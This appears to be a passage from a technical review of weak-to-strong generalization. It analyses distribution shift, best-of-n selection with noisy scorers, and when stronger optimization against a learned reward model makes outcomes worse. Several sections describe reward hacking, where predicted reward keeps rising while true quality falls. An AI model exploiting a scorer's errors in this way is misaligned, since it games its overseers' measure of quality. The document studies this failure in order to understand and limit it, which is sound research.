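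The student can still do worse than the teacher in other cases. Suppose the teacher was trained only on inputs with typical backgrounds, half of the student's training inputs have atypical backgrounds, and all test inputs have typical ones. With the same p and m, the teacher's error is 2 and the student's is 7.25. The teacher labels atypical inputs poorly because it was never trained on any. The student has no background feature with which to fit those errors, so it fits them by changing its coefficients on the core features, which also raises its error on typical inputs.

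Experiments on four image datasets support the main pattern. Liu, Dong and Lei trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of five vision networks and varied the minority share in the student's data. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, balancing the student's data increased the gain. When the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, the gain was positive if the student's data had the same imbalance, but it shrank as that data became more balanced. Collecting more representative inputs for the student can therefore reduce the gain if the teacher has not learned from similar inputs.

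As a remedy, they also propose retraining the student on the inputs where it is most confident, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a pseudo-label less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident subset contained fewer minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

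In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the other main study of shifted inputs, the teacher learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelled artificially corrupted ones. The student, trained and tested on the corrupted photographs, did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. This is the opposite of Ildiz and colleagues' special case, in which the student gained because its teacher's data hid the weak features.

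The same paper found that teachers trained from different random starting points vary much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data. Its remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much to weight each one while the student trains. Training starts on inputs where all the teachers agree, because an untrained student would otherwise favor whichever teacher it already resembles. RAVEN usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without access to true labels. On shifted data, it beat the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in preference alignment.

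The preference experiment involves a language model that generates text, but the student still does not choose its training inputs. In one version, the teacher learned from comparisons of helpfulness and then labelled existing pairs of responses for harmlessness, and the student trained on those fixed pairs. The shift between the teacher's training and its labelling task did not grow as the student improved.

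### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose each candidate's true value and the scorer's error are independent standard normals, and the score is their sum. For a random candidate, value and error both average zero. The score has variance 2, and the highest of 1,000 standard normals is about 3.24 on average, so the winner's average score is √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally on average, so each accounts for about 2.3.

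If a student with an error variance of only 0.06 scores the candidates instead, the winner's average value rises to about 3.1 and its average error falls to about 0.2. The error variance falls by the same amount as in the earlier worked example for Dong and colleagues' formula, which had a teacher-student overlap of 10. A perfect scorer would reach 3.24, so the student closes about 90% of the gap.

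The benefit of adding candidates grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that the expected maximum of n standard normals is at most √(2 log n). For a million candidates the expected maximum is about 4.9, only about 1.5 times the value for 1,000.

However, the average squared error does not determine these results. The next table shows the winner's average true value and adds a scorer that is exactly right about 99.9% of candidates and overrates the other 0.1% by 10 points.

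| Scorer's error | Average squared error | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Normal, variance 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 overrated by 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If the first scorer is the teacher and the third is its student, the student has removed 90% of the teacher's squared error. The student also chooses better than the teacher among 10 or 100 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that the student badly overrates at least one, and such a candidate almost always wins. The winner's squared error therefore averages about 63, or 630 times the student's usual level, not far below the limit of 1,000 times. For the normal error with variance 1, the increase is only about sixfold.

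A gain in squared error can also leave selection unchanged, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. In the first numerical example for Moniri and Hassani, the student with unlimited pseudo-labels improved on its teacher by shrinking every coefficient by a quarter, so it ranks any set of candidates as its teacher does and picks the same candidate.

The reverse happens with Wu and Sahai's classifier, which improves selection much more than its squared error suggests. In the main example, with about 32,000 pseudo-labels, its squared error is barely better than that of a model that always predicts zero. But when it picks the best of 1,000 inputs, the chosen input's true feature x* averages about 3.1, compared with about 0.8 when the teacher picks.

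When score and value are jointly normal, the average value of the highest-scoring candidate is the correlation between score and value, times the standard deviation of the value, times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. More candidates therefore always help if the correlation is positive. Score and value are jointly normal in every linear model with Gaussian inputs in the table of assumptions, at least for real-valued targets, because the truth and the model are both weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers. So best-of-n selection would not turn weak-to-strong gains into losses in these models. But this follows from the choice of Gaussian inputs, and real reward models may behave differently.

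### When more selection makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published an influential study of this problem in 2023, which they called reward model overoptimization. Optimizing against a learned reward can keep raising the predicted reward while the true reward falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking for the case that involves only selection, where it begins when the true reward starts to fall while the predicted reward is still rising.

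Gui and colleagues show how the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose half of the candidates are right, right answers score one point higher than wrong ones, and the scorer adds an independent error to each score. Among candidates with a very high score s, the odds that an answer is right equal the error density at s − 1 divided by the error density at s.

- For a standard normal error, this ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit. The winner is almost certainly right once there are enough candidates.
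- For a Laplace error with scale 1, whose density falls as e^(−s), the ratio is always e. The winner is right at most 73% of the time, however many candidates there are.
- For an error with a power-law tail, the ratio tends to 1. An extreme score then reveals almost nothing about the answer, and the winner is eventually right only half the time, as if picked at random.

With power-law errors, selection helps at first and then stops helping. Gui and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. Under Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the winner's true value peaked and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

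Selection can do worse than random choice when the size of the error depends on the true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that even normally distributed scores can lead to reward hacking if the scores of wrong answers vary enough. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both are equally common, any score above about 3.5 is more likely to come from a wrong answer, and at a score of 6, wrong answers are about 60 times as common as right ones. About 1 candidate in 125 scores above 3.5, so the problem appears only with a hundred or more candidates.

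This matters for weak-to-strong training because the theorems average the error over all inputs. A student could have a low average error and still be erratic on bad outputs, especially if most of its training data consisted of good outputs.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn an average error into a guarantee on the quality of the winner. They compare best-of-n with a better policy that chooses its outputs using the true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the scorer's average squared error is ε, the shortfall is at most of order

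K log(1/ε)/n + √(nε)

where K measures how rarely the original model produces the kind of output that the better policy would choose. The first term reflects the risk that no candidate is good, and the second the risk of choosing an overrated one. They also prove that the second term is necessary, because there are problems on which the shortfall really does grow as √(nε), up to logarithmic factors.

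Combining this bound with the earlier theorems shows how much a weak-to-strong gain could help. With the best number of candidates n, the guaranteed shortfall is of order ε^(1/3). Suppose the teacher has an error of 0.01 and the student achieves the quadratic rate, with an error of 0.0001. Ignoring constants, logarithms and K, replacing the teacher with the student reduces the guaranteed shortfall from about 0.22 to 0.05 and raises the best n from about 5 to 22. The student therefore makes it safe to select from more candidates, but a hundredfold reduction in error raises n less than fivefold.

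Huang and colleagues do better by choosing a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top one. This limits C to a value set in advance, so generating more candidates does not weaken the guarantee. The shortfall is of order √ε for fixed K, or 0.01 for the same student, and no method can guarantee a better rate.

Training a model directly on the scores can raise C much further than selecting among a few candidates. Developers often penalize the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, but a small divergence does not imply a small C. Suppose training moves 1% of the model's probability onto outputs that together had a one-in-a-million probability. The divergence is only about 0.08, yet those outputs are now 10,000 times as likely. If the scorer overrates each of them by 100 points, they contributed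 only 0.01 to its average squared error under the original model, but the model's average score now rises by 1 with no improvement in true value.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares best-of-n with training under a divergence penalty when high scores are rare, but not as rare as under a normal distribution. For tails that fall roughly as e^(−x^θ), it shows that best-of-n can raise the average score by at most about (log n)^(1/θ), and so avoids the severe failures that are possible with penalized training. This is compatible with the result of Gui and colleagues that selection eventually stops helping when θ is below 1, because the benefit can disappear even when the increase in score is bounded.

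### Reward models in practice

Best-of-n selection with real reward models fails less often than the theory allows. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on the same code-generation task. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, choosing the best of 32 was 8 to 17 points less accurate than choosing at random.

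Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets and scored them with four reward models. None of the models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One showed a decline when given only the answer, but not when a placeholder replaced the question. The changed format, rather than the missing information, may therefore have caused the decline.

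Huang and colleagues found that on grade-school mathematics problems, with an older reward model called OASST, accuracy rose at first and then fell as they increased the number of candidates, while the predicted reward kept rising. Their own selection rule avoided the decline.

These results are limited evidence about much stronger optimization. Gui and colleagues prove that an error confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until the number of candidates is around 1/δ. A test with 256 candidates therefore cannot rule out a failure with 10,000, as the scorer with rare errors shows.

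But ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit on the number of candidates would help. If weak-to-strong training improves a reward model's ranking, it may well make moderate selection safer too. The experiments did not test this, because none of the reward models learned from a weaker model's labels. A direct test would have a weak teacher and its student score the same candidates, then compare the true quality of their choices as the number of candidates grows.

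### What the theorems set out to explain

Fixing the inputs is reasonable in these papers because they set out to explain the 2023 experiment, in which the inputs were also fixed. Medvedev and colleagues list search and reinforcement learning as other ways for a student to surpass its teacher, and ask whether greater size alone can be enough. Wu and Sahai assume that unlabelled inputs come from the true distribution and suggest extending their methods to synthetic data.

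Reward modelling is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, so the theory can apply to that stage. Burns and colleagues recovered little of the performance gap in reward modelling, and they measured this before any model was optimized against the resulting scores.

The theorems could also apply to each round of a longer process. After a round of optimization, developers could collect the model's new outputs, have the teacher label them, and train a new student. The inputs would again be fixed during training, and the student might again improve on its teacher. But the relevant error would now be the teacher's error on the new outputs, which could be up to C times as large as before. The teacher did not learn from such outputs, and earlier rounds may have favored the ones it overrates.
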